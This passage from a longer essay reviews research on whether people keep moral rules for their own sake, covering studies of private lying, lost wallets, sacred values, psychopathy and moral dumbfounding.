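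Adding practical reasons to obey made less difference than one might expect. When jumping the light cancelled a one-dollar donation to the Red Cross, obedience rose by about 7 percentage points. Adding a 10 per cent chance of losing all the money had almost no effect, while a 90 per cent chance raised obedience to 78 per cent. Someone acting only for personal gain would have obeyed only in the last case.

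### Lies that nobody can catch

The stakes in the traffic-light task were under a dollar, and participants could break the rule without lying. A larger set of studies comes closer to Bobby Jones's situation. Participants roll a die or toss a coin in private, report the result and receive more money for some results than for others. The experimenter can't tell whether any one person lied but can compare the group's reports with what chance would produce.

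Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined 90 such studies, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. They used a scale on which 0 means that a group claimed as much as honest people would and 1 means that everyone claimed the maximum. The average was 0.234. If a die paid one dollar for each spot, honest reports would average $3.50, the maximum claim would be $6, and a score of 0.234 would mean an average claim of about $4.10. People gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

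Higher stakes hardly changed this. The maximum gain from lying ranged from a few cents to $50, and each extra dollar changed the average report by no more than 0.005 in either direction. People didn't learn to lie with repetition either. In some studies they reported up to 50 times, and repeated reports were lower on average. Both results are evidence against the idea that honesty is a strategy, although $50 is far less than a dishonest treasurer could take.

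An average of 0.234 could mean that about a quarter of people always claim the maximum and the rest are honest, or that many people lie a little. At least some people do lie a little, because with a six-sided die people claim the second-best number more often than they would roll it by chance. Someone who rolls a two and reports a five gives up the extra dollar she would have got for reporting a six, and presumably makes her lie more plausible.

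This suggests that people want to look honest as well as be honest. Abeler and colleagues tested this idea in new experiments with more than 1,600 students. In one, participants drew a chip worth £4 or £10 from an envelope and wrote down which they had drawn. In one group, 10 per cent of the chips were worth £10, and in the other, 60 per cent were. By chance, 131 people in each group should have drawn a £4 chip. In the first group, 80 people reported one, so about 39 per cent of those who drew it must have lied, assuming nobody lied to get less. In the second group, 43 people reported one, so by the same reasoning about 67 per cent lied.

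The number of £10 chips in the envelope would not affect a person who cared only about telling the truth. But a claim to have drawn one looks less suspicious when they are common, so someone who cares about appearances can lie more comfortably in the group with more £10 chips. In another comparison, participants exaggerated less when a computer recorded what they had really drawn, even though the experimenters could not find out who had sat at which computer.

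Only two of the many explanations the paper formalizes fit all the results, and both combine a wish to be honest with a wish to be seen as honest. If people cared only about being seen as honest, they would often all give the same report, which never happened in the 90 studies. Byrnes's approval reward would fit these findings fairly well, since the participants seem to have cared about the opinion of someone who could never identify them.

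### Returning a stranger's wallet

Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues tested the question outside the laboratory in *Civic honesty around the globe*. Their assistants visited 355 cities in 40 countries and handed in 17,303 wallets at the front desks of banks, hotels, museums, post offices and public offices. Each assistant claimed to have found the wallet in the street, asked the employee to take care of it and left. The wallets were transparent and held a key, a shopping list and business cards with an email address. Some also held $13.45 in local currency.

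The employees contacted the owners of 51 per cent of the wallets with money in them and 40 per cent of the empty ones. The rate was higher for wallets with money in 38 of the 40 countries. If honesty were a strategy, the employees should have kept more of the wallets with money. In Britain, Poland and the United States, where some wallets contained $94.15, employees reported 46 per cent of the empty wallets, 61 per cent of those with the smaller sum and 72 per cent of those with the larger one. In a sample of the returned wallets, over 98 per cent of the money was still there.

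Cohn and colleagues asked 279 leading economists and 299 other people to predict the American results. On average, the economists expected employees to return slightly fewer of the wallets with the most money, while the others expected a much larger fall, from 73 to 55 per cent. Only 29 per cent of the economists and 18 per cent of the others correctly predicted a rise.

Fear of getting caught doesn't seem to explain the effect of money, because security cameras, other people in the room and stricter laws on lost property made no meaningful difference to it. Concern for the owner explains part of why people return wallets. In the same three countries, removing the key, which is useless to anyone but the owner, lowered the return rate by 9 percentage points. Cohn and colleagues propose that the amount of money matters because people dislike seeing themselves as thieves. Survey respondents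 said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it contained more cash.

But the employees were not anonymous, since each had accepted the wallet at work from a person who might come back and ask about it. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site on ethics, adds that this person had apparently just passed up the chance to keep the money, which may have prompted the employee to be honest too. These doubts apply more to the overall level of honesty than to the rise in honesty with the amount of money, though an employee might think the person more likely to ask about a wallet with more money in it.

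Avoiding the feeling of being a thief may also count as a gain. Cohn says in the University of Zurich's announcement that people's image of themselves as honest matters more to them than quick money. If so, they return the wallet partly to protect that image, much as Jones may have confessed to avoid a bad conscience. Someone who thinks people value the rule itself can reply that keeping the wallet damages the image only because the person already thinks theft is wrong. We could settle this by offering the person a pill that let them keep the money and still feel honest. Someone who cared about honesty itself would refuse it, like the parents who want their child to be fed and don't merely want to believe that it has been.

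### When people can feel fair without being fair

In a 2007 study, Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang asked participants to choose between two divisions of money. One gave the chooser $6 and a stranger $1, and the other gave them $5 each. Fourteen of 19 people chose the equal division. In a second version, the chooser still got $6 or $5, but the screen hid the stranger's payments. These were either the same as before or swapped, so that the stranger got $5 if the chooser took $6, and $1 if the chooser took $5. The chooser could click a button to find out for free.

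Fourteen of the 32 people in this version didn't click. When the payments were the same as before, only 6 of 16 choosers ended up with the equal division. The groups were small, but a 2023 analysis by Linh Vu and colleagues supports the finding. It combined experiments of this kind with 6,531 participants, 40 per cent of whom avoided the information. Generous choices were about 16 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when they were given it.

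In the envelope game, an agent who refuses to look gives up a chance to profit, but in Dana's experiment some choosers profited by refusing to look at the harm they might do. Someone who wanted the stranger to do well would have clicked the button to find out, while someone who only wanted to avoid feeling mean had a reason not to. Most people clicked, so the experiment is evidence that a large minority have a weak attachment to fairness, not that fairness is always a pretence.

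In a 1997 experiment by the psychologist Daniel Batson, participants assigned one task to themselves and another to a stranger, who would think that chance had decided. One task came with tickets for a prize draw and the other was dull. Participants were given a coin and told that most people thought it fairest to give both people an equal chance, for example by tossing a coin. Ten of the 20 participants tossed it, and nine of those ten gave themselves the better task. With a fair coin, at least nine of ten people would win the toss only about once in every 90 sets of ten tosses.

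Some of them must have ignored the coin or tossed it again, yet those who had tossed it considered their decision more moral than those who had not bothered. In later experiments Batson and his colleagues labelled the sides of the coin to remove any ambiguity about who had won, and most tossers still came out ahead. When they sat people in front of a mirror, half of those who tossed the coin got the better task, as chance would predict. Batson concluded that many people want to appear moral, even to themselves, while avoiding the cost of being so. (People also cheat more readily when someone or something else does it for them.)

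These studies are the best evidence against the view that people generally keep rules for their own sake. But they don't fully fit the explanation that people keep rules strategically, because nobody would have punished a participant for openly taking the better task. Half of Batson's participants still tossed a coin and then disregarded the result. They may have been protecting their opinion of themselves instead of a rule about fairness.

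### Values that people refuse to sell

People may hold some values more firmly than fairness about raffle tickets. In 1997 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca studied what they called *protected values*, which are much the same as sacred values. In their questionnaires, people who held such a value tended to think the amount of damage was irrelevant, so that destroying a small forest was as wrong as destroying a large one. They also got angry at the idea of trading the value for something else, and tended to deny that they would ever have to. That denial is a reason to doubt how firmly they held the value, because it is easy to call a value absolute if you never expect to give anything up for it. Baron and Sarah Leshner found in 2000 that people would override protected values when the harm was small and unlikely enough compared with the benefit.

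Tetlock and his colleagues had participants read about a hospital director who could spend a million dollars to save a sick boy or use the money for the hospital's other needs. Participants condemned him for choosing the money, and they thought less of him even when he saved the boy if he took a long time to decide. When he had to choose between two sick boys, they thought better of him for taking a long time. Participants who had read about the forbidden trade were also more willing to volunteer for a good cause afterwards, as though they needed to cleanse themselves morally. These results show how people judge someone else's choice, so they are weaker evidence of what people would do if the money were their own.

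In 2007 Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues reported surveys of 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Each person read one of several hypothetical peace deals that required their side to give up something many people held sacred, such as land or the right of refugees to return. Some versions added a material benefit, such as money, and in others the enemy also gave up something sacred.

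About 46 per cent of the settlers said that Jews could never give up part of the land, whatever the benefit. These settlers, and the Palestinians with equally absolute views, reacted with more anger and more support for violence when a benefit was added to the deal. A symbolic sacrifice by the other side, with no material value, reduced their opposition. Respondents who didn't regard the issue as sacred found the deal more acceptable with the added benefit.

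This is hard to reconcile with a simple strategy, because sellers don't usually get angrier when they are offered more. It might fit a more sophisticated strategy, because a people known to be insulted by money may get better terms, like the owner in Schelling's example who was too proud to sell her house cheaply. Someone answering a political survey may have that in mind. The respondents also risked nothing by their answers. *What Sustains Wars* nevertheless concludes from research of this kind that trying to buy off the most committed fighters could well backfire.

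Populations as a whole look more flexible than the absolutists in the earlier surveys. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* presented representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians with the elements of 256 possible agreements. Both groups preferred 55 of these agreements to the existing situation. The most popular ones combined practical benefits, such as freedom of movement and the release of prisoners, with a symbolic one, the recognition of Israel as a nation state for the Jewish people. The absolutists may have been sincere, but a population that includes many of them can still prefer a compromise.

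### An auction of personal beliefs

In *The price of your soul*, Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012) asked 43 people to choose one statement from each of 62 pairs. The pairs ranged from "You are a Pepsi drinker" and its opposite to statements about believing in God or being willing to kill an innocent person. Participants could then sell any of their answers for real money by naming a price between $1 and $100. If a roll of the dice came out above that price, they received the amount rolled and had to sign a document stating the opposite of what they believed. They could also refuse to sell an answer.

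On average, people put 59 per cent of their answers up for sale. One person offered only 8 per cent, and at least one offered everything. Most of the prices were $1, which suggests that people either didn't mind selling an answer or wouldn't consider it. When 28 participants answered the questions again 6 to 14 months later, they repeated 96 per cent of the answers they had refused to sell. They said they had chosen 73 per cent of these answers on grounds of right and wrong, compared with 28 per cent of the answers they had offered to sell.

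Before the auction, 32 of the participants had read the statements in a brain scanner. Statements they later refused to sell produced more activity in the left temporoparietal junction and the left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, which earlier research had linked to remembering rules. Areas linked to weighing costs and benefits did not show this increase, and some parietal areas were more active for the ones people were willing to sell. Berns and colleagues conclude that people look up sacred values as rules rather than weighing costs and benefits.

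The conclusion is plausible, but it depends on inferring a mental process from where brain activity occurs, and one area can be involved in several processes. The temporoparietal junction, for example, is also active when people think about what others believe. A participant who imagined her mother's reaction to learning that she had renounced God might have produced the same scan, and Byrnes would call the motive in that case approval reward.

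The money was also less tempting than it looks. Participants received the average over all their answers, so a sale for $50 added only about 80 cents to the final payment. Signing the document didn't commit anyone to do anything. Even so, people sold their answers more often than they had said they would when the offers were hypothetical. The two questions differed, since the hypothetical one concerned changing one's behaviour and the auction only required a signature. But the gap is a reason to discount people's claims that they wouldn't trade a value for money when nobody has offered them any.

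People can also give up a sacred value without admitting it. Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Peter Scoblic argued in 2017 that many sacred values are "pseudo-sacred", because people stop insisting on them once somebody describes the trade differently. The hospital director's million dollars, for instance, could pay for equipment that would save other patients. Described that way, the choice is between some patients' lives and others', and a decent person is allowed to make it.

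How damaging this is depends on the exact rule. If the rule forbids exchanging a life for money, a director who buys the equipment has kept it, and the new description gives people true and relevant information. But almost any sum of money could save a life somewhere, so a person who accepts this argument whenever it suits her is barely constrained by her rule. The test would be whether she accepts the argument as readily when she dislikes the result.

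### Why privacy cannot rule out habit

People spend most of their lives among others who will remember what they do. Someone who has learned to be honest in that world may stay honest in a laboratory out of habit, even when it no longer benefits them. In 2016 Alexander Peysakhovich and David Rand showed that even a short experience can carry over. They had some people play a game in which cooperation was worthwhile because partners usually met again, and others play one in which it wasn't because partners usually parted. In the one-off games that followed, people from the first group were more generous to strangers.

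Removing the audience from an experiment doesn't undo participants' years of practice at following rules. The experimenter also can't make participants believe her promise of anonymity, and Delton's argument implies that behaving well can be sensible if there is even a small chance that the promise is false.

Longer experiments would help test whether people keep a rule out of habit, because they should gradually drop a habit when they can see that they always gain by breaking the rule. People who did the traffic-light task alone three times, with the payment questions, showed no sign of a decline, obeying at rates of 50, 63 and 59 per cent. The private-lying studies, which had up to 50 reports, suggest the same. But 50 reports in an afternoon are few compared with a childhood of keeping rules, and a person who never jumps the light doesn't experience what she would gain.

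A better test would let people choose whether to keep a rule. Someone who notices that she still looks the wrong way for cars after moving abroad is glad to lose the habit. Researchers could offer to train honesty out of someone who had learned that it was a leftover from village life and cost her a thousand dollars a year. If she valued honesty, she would refuse and might pay to keep it. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment with large sums of money. The closest evidence is that people often defend their moral rules when others question them, which they seldom do for habits, but they risk little by defending a rule in conversation.

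Even if a rule began where reputation mattered, people could now keep it for its own sake. Piccinini and Schulz think that reward can instil a terminal desire, so a person could start being honest to earn trust and come to want honesty for itself. Wallet return rates varied from 14 to 76 per cent between countries, which suggests that people learn much of their honesty from the society around them, though what they learn could be either a value or a routine.

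### Most people and the strictest minority

The evidence best fits the view that most people keep rules partly for the rules' own sake and partly for what they gain. They give up real money to stay honest when no one can catch them, even after someone has pointed out the cost, which people who cared only about gain would not do. But they give up less money when others are breaking the rule, when a lie would look innocent, or when they can avoid learning whom they hurt. This resembles the intermediate degree of internalization in Gavrilets and Richerson's model, where people value following the rule partly for itself, but too weakly for that to constrain them dependably.

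A minority seems to hold rules much more firmly, but its size depends on how it is measured. The 23 per cent who waited at the light whatever others did gave up less than a dollar by waiting, and no one tested how many would have given up a thousand. The same people may also be strict about one rule and lax about another. Since each participant in that research took part in only one version, the results can't show whether the people who kept the rule when others broke it would also have kept it if offered a large sum to break it.

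The strongest cases come from people researchers chose for their commitment. In *Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values*, 30 supporters of a group associated with Al Qaeda rated how willing they were to fight and die for various causes. Their ratings averaged 6.6 out of 7 for values they held sacred and 3.8 for others. They rated the sacred values faster and with less activity in brain areas involved in deliberate reasoning. Six months later, they still held nearly all the same values sacred. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* cautions that studies like this one chose people for their extreme views, so the findings may not apply to anyone else.

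These men come close to treating their rules as constraints, at least in what they say, and others with similar beliefs have died for them. Together with people like Jones, they make it hard to deny that some people keep some rules at great personal sacrifice and without working out what they would gain by breaking them. It is still uncertain whether they do it for the rule, for God's approval or for the respect of their comrades, because nobody has managed to remove all of those motives at once.

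## People who do not acquire the constraints

Some people learn the same moral rules as everyone else but break nearly all of them when they stand to gain. If evolution and learning reliably produce people who keep the rules, such people should be rare, so their frequency is a test of the reliability claim. Researchers know most about those with *psychopathy*, a set of personality traits that includes a lack of empathy and guilt, shallow emotions, dishonesty, superficial charm and poor impulse control.

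### Who counts as a psychopath

The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley popularised the modern idea of psychopathy in 1941. He thought the emotional traits defined it, so a psychopath might never commit a crime. Most researchers who work in prisons now use the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which the psychologist Robert Hare published in 1991. An assessor interviews the person, reads their files and scores each of 20 items as 0, 1 or 2. A total of 30 or more usually counts as psychopathy. Hare developed the checklist with prisoners, and it gives more weight to crime than Cleckley did. Some items, such as juvenile delinquency, record broken rules, so a high score partly restates the behaviour that researchers want to explain.

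Psychopathy differs from antisocial personality disorder, a diagnosis in the DSM-5, the main American psychiatric manual. *Neuroscientific and Genetic Evidence in Criminal Cases* notes that the manual's editors, after a long debate, did not include psychopathy as a separate disorder. Antisocial personality disorder requires serious misconduct that began before the age of 15, plus at least three of seven adult signs. A lack of remorse is only one of the seven, so an impulsive, aggressive and irresponsible person can qualify even if he feels remorse. Seena Fazel and John Danesh's 2002 review of prison surveys found the disorder in 47 per cent of male prisoners, whereas only about 16 per cent of male prisoners in the PCL-R's North American reference sample scored 30 or more.

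Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, combined 16 samples with 11,497 people outside prisons and clinics. The answer varied a great deal with the measure and the people tested:

| Group or measure | Estimated share with psychopathy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All samples | 4.5% | 1.6–7.9% |
| PCL-R or its short version | 1.2% | 0–3.7% |
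| Other measures, mostly questionnaires | 5.4% | 1.9–9.5% |
| General community | 1.9% | 0–5% |
| University students | 8.1% | 5.7–10.6% |
| Staff of companies and other organisations | 12.9% | 3.2–24.7% |
| Men | 7.9% | 1.6–15.8% |
| Women | 2.9% | 0.5–5.9% |

The high figure for organisations comes from only three samples with 668 people in total. The 1.2 per cent figure is close to Byrnes's rough guess that about 1 per cent of people don't follow norms as ends in themselves, but the agreement doesn't mean much. Sanz-García and colleagues report growing evidence that psychopathy is a matter of degree. If so, the cutoff of 30 is a convention, and someone who scores 25 may also keep few rules for their own sake.

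### Why the usual lessons may fail

*Biomedical moral enhancement for psychopaths* lists a failure to learn from punishment among the traits Cleckley described in psychopaths. In 1957 David Lykken tested this with a maze of levers. At each step one lever was correct, and one of the wrong ones gave an electric shock. Lykken told participants to learn the correct sequence and did not mention avoiding shocks. Psychopathic inmates learned the sequence about as well as other people but were worse at avoiding the levers that shocked them.

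The example of the girl who liked grabbing toys shows what this might do to a child. Grabbing was worth 2 to her and a scolding −10, so she soon learned to avoid it. If a scolding bothered her so little that it counted as −1, each grab would still be worth 1 overall, and the same father could scold her the same way for years without giving her a reason to stop. David Hawes and Mark Dadds found something similar in 2005, when they taught parents of badly behaved young boys to use praise, rewards and time-outs. Boys who showed little guilt or concern for others responded to rewards about as well as the other boys, but less well to time-outs.

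The psychologist James Blair proposed that the problem is how psychopaths respond to other people's distress. Most children find it unpleasant to hear someone else cry. If a girl hits her brother and he cries, she comes to associate hitting with that feeling, even if no adult sees it. A child who doesn't mind the crying doesn't learn this association. In 1997 Blair and his colleagues showed pictures to 18 psychopaths and 18 other offenders while measuring how much their skin sweated. The psychopaths reacted less than the others to pictures of people in distress, but about as much to threatening pictures.

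That last result fits poorly with the idea that psychopaths are generally fearless. Joseph Newman has argued that they can feel fear but have trouble noticing a threat while they concentrate on something else. In a 2010 experiment, his team showed prisoners red or green letters and gave shocks after some of the red ones. Psychopaths startled as strongly as other prisoners at a sudden noise during the red letters when they had to report the colour, but less strongly when the task was about the letters themselves. *Rational, emotional, or both?* likewise says that psychopaths can respond to emotional information when they attend to it, but are less likely to use it in later decisions. A psychopath intent on robbing a till may therefore give little thought to prison or the shopkeeper, although both would trouble him if someone pointed them out.

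Psychopathic traits may also change what people enjoy. Foulkes, McCrory and colleagues (2014), in *Inverted Social Reward*, gave questionnaires to 505 people, mostly Americans recruited online. Those with more psychopathic traits reported less pleasure in treating others kindly and fairly (a correlation of −0.45) and more in being cruel or using people (0.70). Overlap between the questionnaires partly explains the second correlation, because someone who admits on one to manipulating people will probably admit on the other to enjoying it. If kindness brings a person less pleasure, she will also get less reward for it in ordinary family life.

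Enjoyment of admiration was almost unrelated to psychopathic traits, with a correlation of 0.05. This fits poorly with Byrnes's view that psychopaths feel little or no approval reward. He could reply that few people in an online sample are psychopaths, or that enjoying admiration is different from minding disapproval. The result at least suggests that people can want admiration without wanting to deserve it.

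None of these explanations is generally accepted. In *Psychopathy Unmasked*, Larsen (2025) argues that the science is weak and that the legal system has misused the diagnosis. His analysis of decades of Canadian research found little scientific evidence for the most common theories, according to the University of Toronto's *Outdated understanding of psychopathy impairs treatment, contributes to stigma*. His criticism applies especially to small laboratory studies of prisoners, such as Blair's. The simpler observation that some people feel much less guilt than others is harder to dismiss.

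### Knowing the rule and not caring

A person might break rules because she never understood them. Psychologists have tested this by comparing moral offences, such as hitting a waiter, with breaches of convention, such as wearing pyjamas to a restaurant. Even young children usually think that hitting would still be wrong if the person in charge allowed it, but that wearing pyjamas would be fine.

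In 1995 Blair asked ten psychopaths and ten other inmates of British secure hospitals whether breaking moral rules and conventions would still be wrong with permission. The psychopaths distinguished much less between the two because they said that breaking conventions would also be wrong even with permission. Blair had expected them to treat hitting as a mere breach of manners instead. He suggested that they wanted to show the staff how well they had learned the rules, and that they overdid it because they could not feel the difference between moral rules and conventions.

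Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, tried to remove the incentive to exaggerate. They told 109 prisoners that exactly half of the listed acts were moral offences and asked them to identify which. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners did. The philosopher Neil Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, objects that this made the task too easy, because a clever prisoner who knows how many acts belong in each group can work out the rest from how other people talk. He points out that intelligence accounted for much of the difference in scores. Prisoners with the emotional traits of psychopathy, however, did worse, as Levy also notes. The experiment therefore shows that many psychopaths can sort the acts correctly, though perhaps not in the same way as other people.

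*Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010) compared how 14 psychopaths in a Dutch forensic hospital, 23 other offenders and 35 men with no convictions responded to moral dilemmas like the runaway trolley. All three groups were more willing to cause a death by flipping a switch from a distance than by pushing someone, and the groups did not differ reliably. In a separate stress test, levels of the hormone cortisol rose in the other two groups but not in the psychopaths. Cima and colleagues concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but do not care about it.

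The study included only 14 psychopaths, though, so it could easily have missed a real difference. In four of the eleven dilemmas where harming one person would help others, the psychopaths approved of the harm noticeably more often. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined results from 4,376 people and found a small correlation of 0.14 between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement, so psychopathy accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation. The correlation was 0.18 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones, so 0.14 may be too high. However, most of the participants were students or members of the public, so the result may be less informative about the most severe cases.

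*High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, a study of 102 French students by Tassy and colleagues, found that those with more psychopathic traits judged the acts in moral dilemmas much as others did, but gave different answers about what they would do themselves. Knowledge of society's standards may still play some part. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, describes an American study that asked some participants for their own view of an act and others for society's view. The results suggested that people with more psychopathic traits differ from others both in their personal standards and in what they think society accepts.

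On balance, most psychopaths seem to know the rules well enough to follow them if they wanted to. This supports the earlier point that a child can infer a rule from examples without coming to value it. It also means that a test of moral knowledge is a poor way to find out who has a constraint, because a psychopath may pass it.

### The same home and a different child

Psychopathy could come from bad parenting or from inborn differences between children, and twin studies help to separate the two. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins are much more alike in some trait than fraternal twins are, genes probably explain the extra similarity.

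In 2005 Essi Viding, Blair and colleagues used teachers' ratings of 3,687 pairs of seven-year-old British twins to study *callous-unemotional traits*. These include a lack of guilt and little concern for others' feelings, and are a childhood counterpart of the emotional side of psychopathy. Genes accounted for about 67 per cent of the difference between very callous children and the rest, and the home that twins shared accounted for very little. The genetic influence on serious behaviour problems was about 81 per cent in children who were also callous and 30 per cent in those who were not, where the shared home mattered about as much as genes. So children seem to become rule-breakers in at least two ways, and upbringing explains much more of the behaviour of those who are not callous.

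Parents may still be able to help despite the figure of 67 per cent, because it describes only the range of homes that those children had. A kind of care that few parents provide might still work. Luke Hyde and his colleagues found a hint of this in a 2016 study that followed 561 adopted children. Toddlers whose biological mothers had a more antisocial history tended to be more callous, although those mothers had not raised them. The link was weaker when the adoptive mother gave a lot of praise and encouragement.

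In a 1997 study, Grazyna Kochanska found that the best way to foster a conscience depends on the child's temperament. Fearful toddlers developed a stronger conscience if their mothers used gentle discipline. For fearless toddlers, gentle discipline made little difference, and a warm relationship with the mother mattered more. A mild rebuke may not worry a fearless child enough for her to learn from it, but she may still want to cooperate with someone she enjoys being with.

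The clearest cases of people who fail to learn moral rules despite a good upbringing involve early brain injury. In 1999 Steven Anderson, Antonio Damasio and colleagues described two young adults with early damage to the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain, which helps people plan and control themselves. A vehicle had run over one of them when she was 15 months old, and surgeons had removed a tumour from the other when he was three months old. Both grew up in stable middle-class families with well-behaved brothers and sisters, yet they lied, stole, showed little guilt and did not improve when punished. People who suffer similar damage as adults also behave badly but can usually still explain what is right, whereas these two reasoned about moral problems like much younger children, mainly in terms of avoiding punishment.

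This evidence comes from only two people, and their offences were more impulsive than those of a calculating psychopath. In 2014 Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues studied eight people with childhood damage to part of the same region. These people were more willing than others to approve of selfish acts that harmed someone or broke moral rules, especially if the damage had happened before the age of five. This part of the brain seems to be needed to acquire a constraint as well as to act on it later. The first two patients' brothers and sisters are equally important evidence, because they show that the parents' teaching worked on children without the damage.

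### Why selection has not removed them

Selection may have left some people unable to internalize norms, even if doing so brought many advantages. In 1995 the psychologist Linda Mealey proposed that selection maintains a small number of cheats, because cheating becomes less rewarding as it becomes more common and people grow more careful. She thought that some people inherit this way of life, while others take it up because of a harsh childhood or poor prospects.

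The trust game described earlier reached a balance of this kind at about one cheat for every four honest trustees. Psychopaths are far rarer than that, but the proportion of cheats depends on the payoffs. If a truster lost 10 instead of 1 by trusting a cheat, she would stay careful even when cheats were scarce, and selection would settle at one cheat for every forty honest trustees. Mealey's theory is therefore compatible with a low rate of psychopathy, but also with almost any other rate.

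Byrnes doubts the theory because people in small groups learn one another's character over years, however wary they are of strangers. A 1976 report by the anthropologist Jane Murphy supports him. Yupik people in Alaska told her they had a word, *kunlangeta*, for a man who knows what he should do but doesn't do it, such as one who repeatedly lies, cheats and steals. When she asked what would have happened to such a man in the past, one said somebody would have pushed him off the ice when nobody else was looking. A defender of Mealey could answer that the word would not exist unless such men kept turning up.

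Byrnes prefers the view that psychopaths are at the far end of ordinary variation. Selection may favour a mixture of bold and timid people, or of warm and cool ones, and occasionally a child inherits an extreme combination that benefits nobody, including the child. He notes that psychopathy is roughly as common as schizophrenia and profound autism, which he thinks were very unlikely to help hunter-gatherers survive. *Promoting a Safe Environment in Our Cities* quotes Kent Kiehl and Morris Hoffman, who say psychopathy is twice as common as schizophrenia, which is close enough for his comparison to hold.

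The evidence that psychopathy is a matter of degree fits Byrnes's view well, but selection can also maintain a continuous range of trustworthiness, and Byrnes himself thinks that it maintains variety in many aspects of personality. A 2001 study by Martin Lalumière, Grant Harris and Marnie Rice counts against the idea that psychopathy is simply a defect. They measured how closely the left and right sides of people's bodies matched, since problems in early development tend to make bodies less symmetrical. Psychopathic offenders were more symmetrical than other violent offenders. This result fits both Mealey's view that psychopathy is an inherited strategy and Byrnes's view that it is an extreme personality in a healthy person.

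How avoidable these failures are depends on which explanation is right. If Mealey is right, selection that produces honest people also creates an opportunity for cheats, so no population shaped this way would be free of them. If Byrnes is right, psychopathy is a by-product of variety among learners, and a process that produced more uniform learners might avoid it or might give them all the same fault.

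### Variation among everyone else

Most people who break rules are not psychopaths. In a 2016 study of 2,568 young people in 23 countries, Simon Gächter and Jonathan Schulz examined how much ordinary honesty depends on the surrounding society. They ranked the countries by how common corruption, tax evasion and electoral fraud had been in 2003, when the participants were too young to have taken part. Each participant did a version of the private die-rolling task described earlier, rolling twice and reporting the first roll. A report of one to five paid that many units of money, and a six paid nothing.

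Claims would have averaged 2.5 units if everyone had been honest and 5 if everyone had claimed the maximum. Participants claimed about 3.2 on average in countries where rule-breaking was less common and about 3.5 where it was more common, so they took roughly 30 and 40 per cent, respectively, of what they could have gained by lying. Many seem to have bent the rule instead of ignoring it. Someone who reports the better of two rolls, telling herself that she did at least roll that number, would average 3.47.

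The study can't show that corruption makes people dishonest, because dishonest people also make a country more corrupt, and a third factor such as poverty could affect both. The participants were mostly students, who may differ from the rest of their country's population. But differences in the learners alone are unlikely to explain national differences this large, and the wide range in how many wallets people returned is further evidence of this.

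Even in the countries with the most rule-breaking, participants gave up more than half of what they could have taken. Human upbringing in very different societies therefore gives most people some reluctance to cheat, but the strength of that reluctance is much less consistent. A few people end up with almost none, including some whose siblings learned the same rules in the same home without difficulty.

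## What reflection does to taboos and moral rules

Someone brought up to think it wrong to charge a friend interest may ask why and find she has no answer. She can then drop the rule or keep it without a reason. How people respond is relevant to the stability claim, because an agent that becomes better at reasoning will probably question more of its rules.

### Rules that people cannot explain

*Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000) reports an experiment in which an interviewer challenged about 30 University of Virginia students to defend their moral reactions. In one story, a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, have sex once while travelling together. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. The students also heard a story about cannibalism, and the experimenters asked them to drink juice that had touched a sterilised cockroach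 and to sign away their souls (*The causal cognition of wrong doing*).

The interviewer answered each common objection. If a student mentioned birth defects, for example, he pointed to the contraception. At the start 20 per cent of the students said that what Julie and Mark did was OK, and by the end 32 per cent did. Many of the others ran out of reasons but still thought it was wrong. Jonathan Haidt concluded that people make such judgements from a quick feeling and look for reasons afterwards.

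Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that the students had reasons but felt unable to use them. They asked 24 students how believable it was, on a scale from 0 to 100, that the siblings' relationship would not suffer, and the average answer was about 25. They then interviewed 28 others, of whom 21 disapproved of the act. None of those who heard the interviewer's counterarguments changed their minds, and 15 of the 21 said at some point that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. Yet all 21 expected the act to have bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, most said they had felt pressed to answer as if no harm could follow.

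In a third study, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who had no reason to disapprove. Only 14 of 53 students believed both that the act was harmless and that harmless acts are not wrong. Four of these 14 had still called the act "not OK". In interviews, one explained he had only meant that society disapproves. Another withdrew her judgement, and a third kept hers but gave up the principle that harmless acts are never wrong. The fourth, one student out of 53, stuck to his disapproval without resolving the contradiction.

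This estimate may be too low, because people can agree with a reason that played no part in their judgement. *Reasons or rationalizations* (2020) makes this objection and reports that few participants applied reasons about harm consistently across situations. In a simpler test, McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, let participants answer that an act was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason. Of the participants, 21 of 42 in China and 89 of 181 in India gave this answer for at least one of four stories. In India, more people gave it for pushing a man in front of a trolley to save five people (26 per cent) than for incest (18 per cent), so difficulty in giving a reason isn't limited to harmless taboos.

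One explanation is that people rarely discuss taboos. In 2016 a committee of the Scottish Parliament took less than a minute to reject a petition to legalise incest between consenting adults. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* suggests that people learn to class such acts as wrong and then change the subject, so they never learn what might justify the rule. A rule learned this way can still have a good justification. For example, a cook may know not to leave cooked rice out overnight but not know that bacteria in it can survive boiling.

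### Whether more thought changes people's minds

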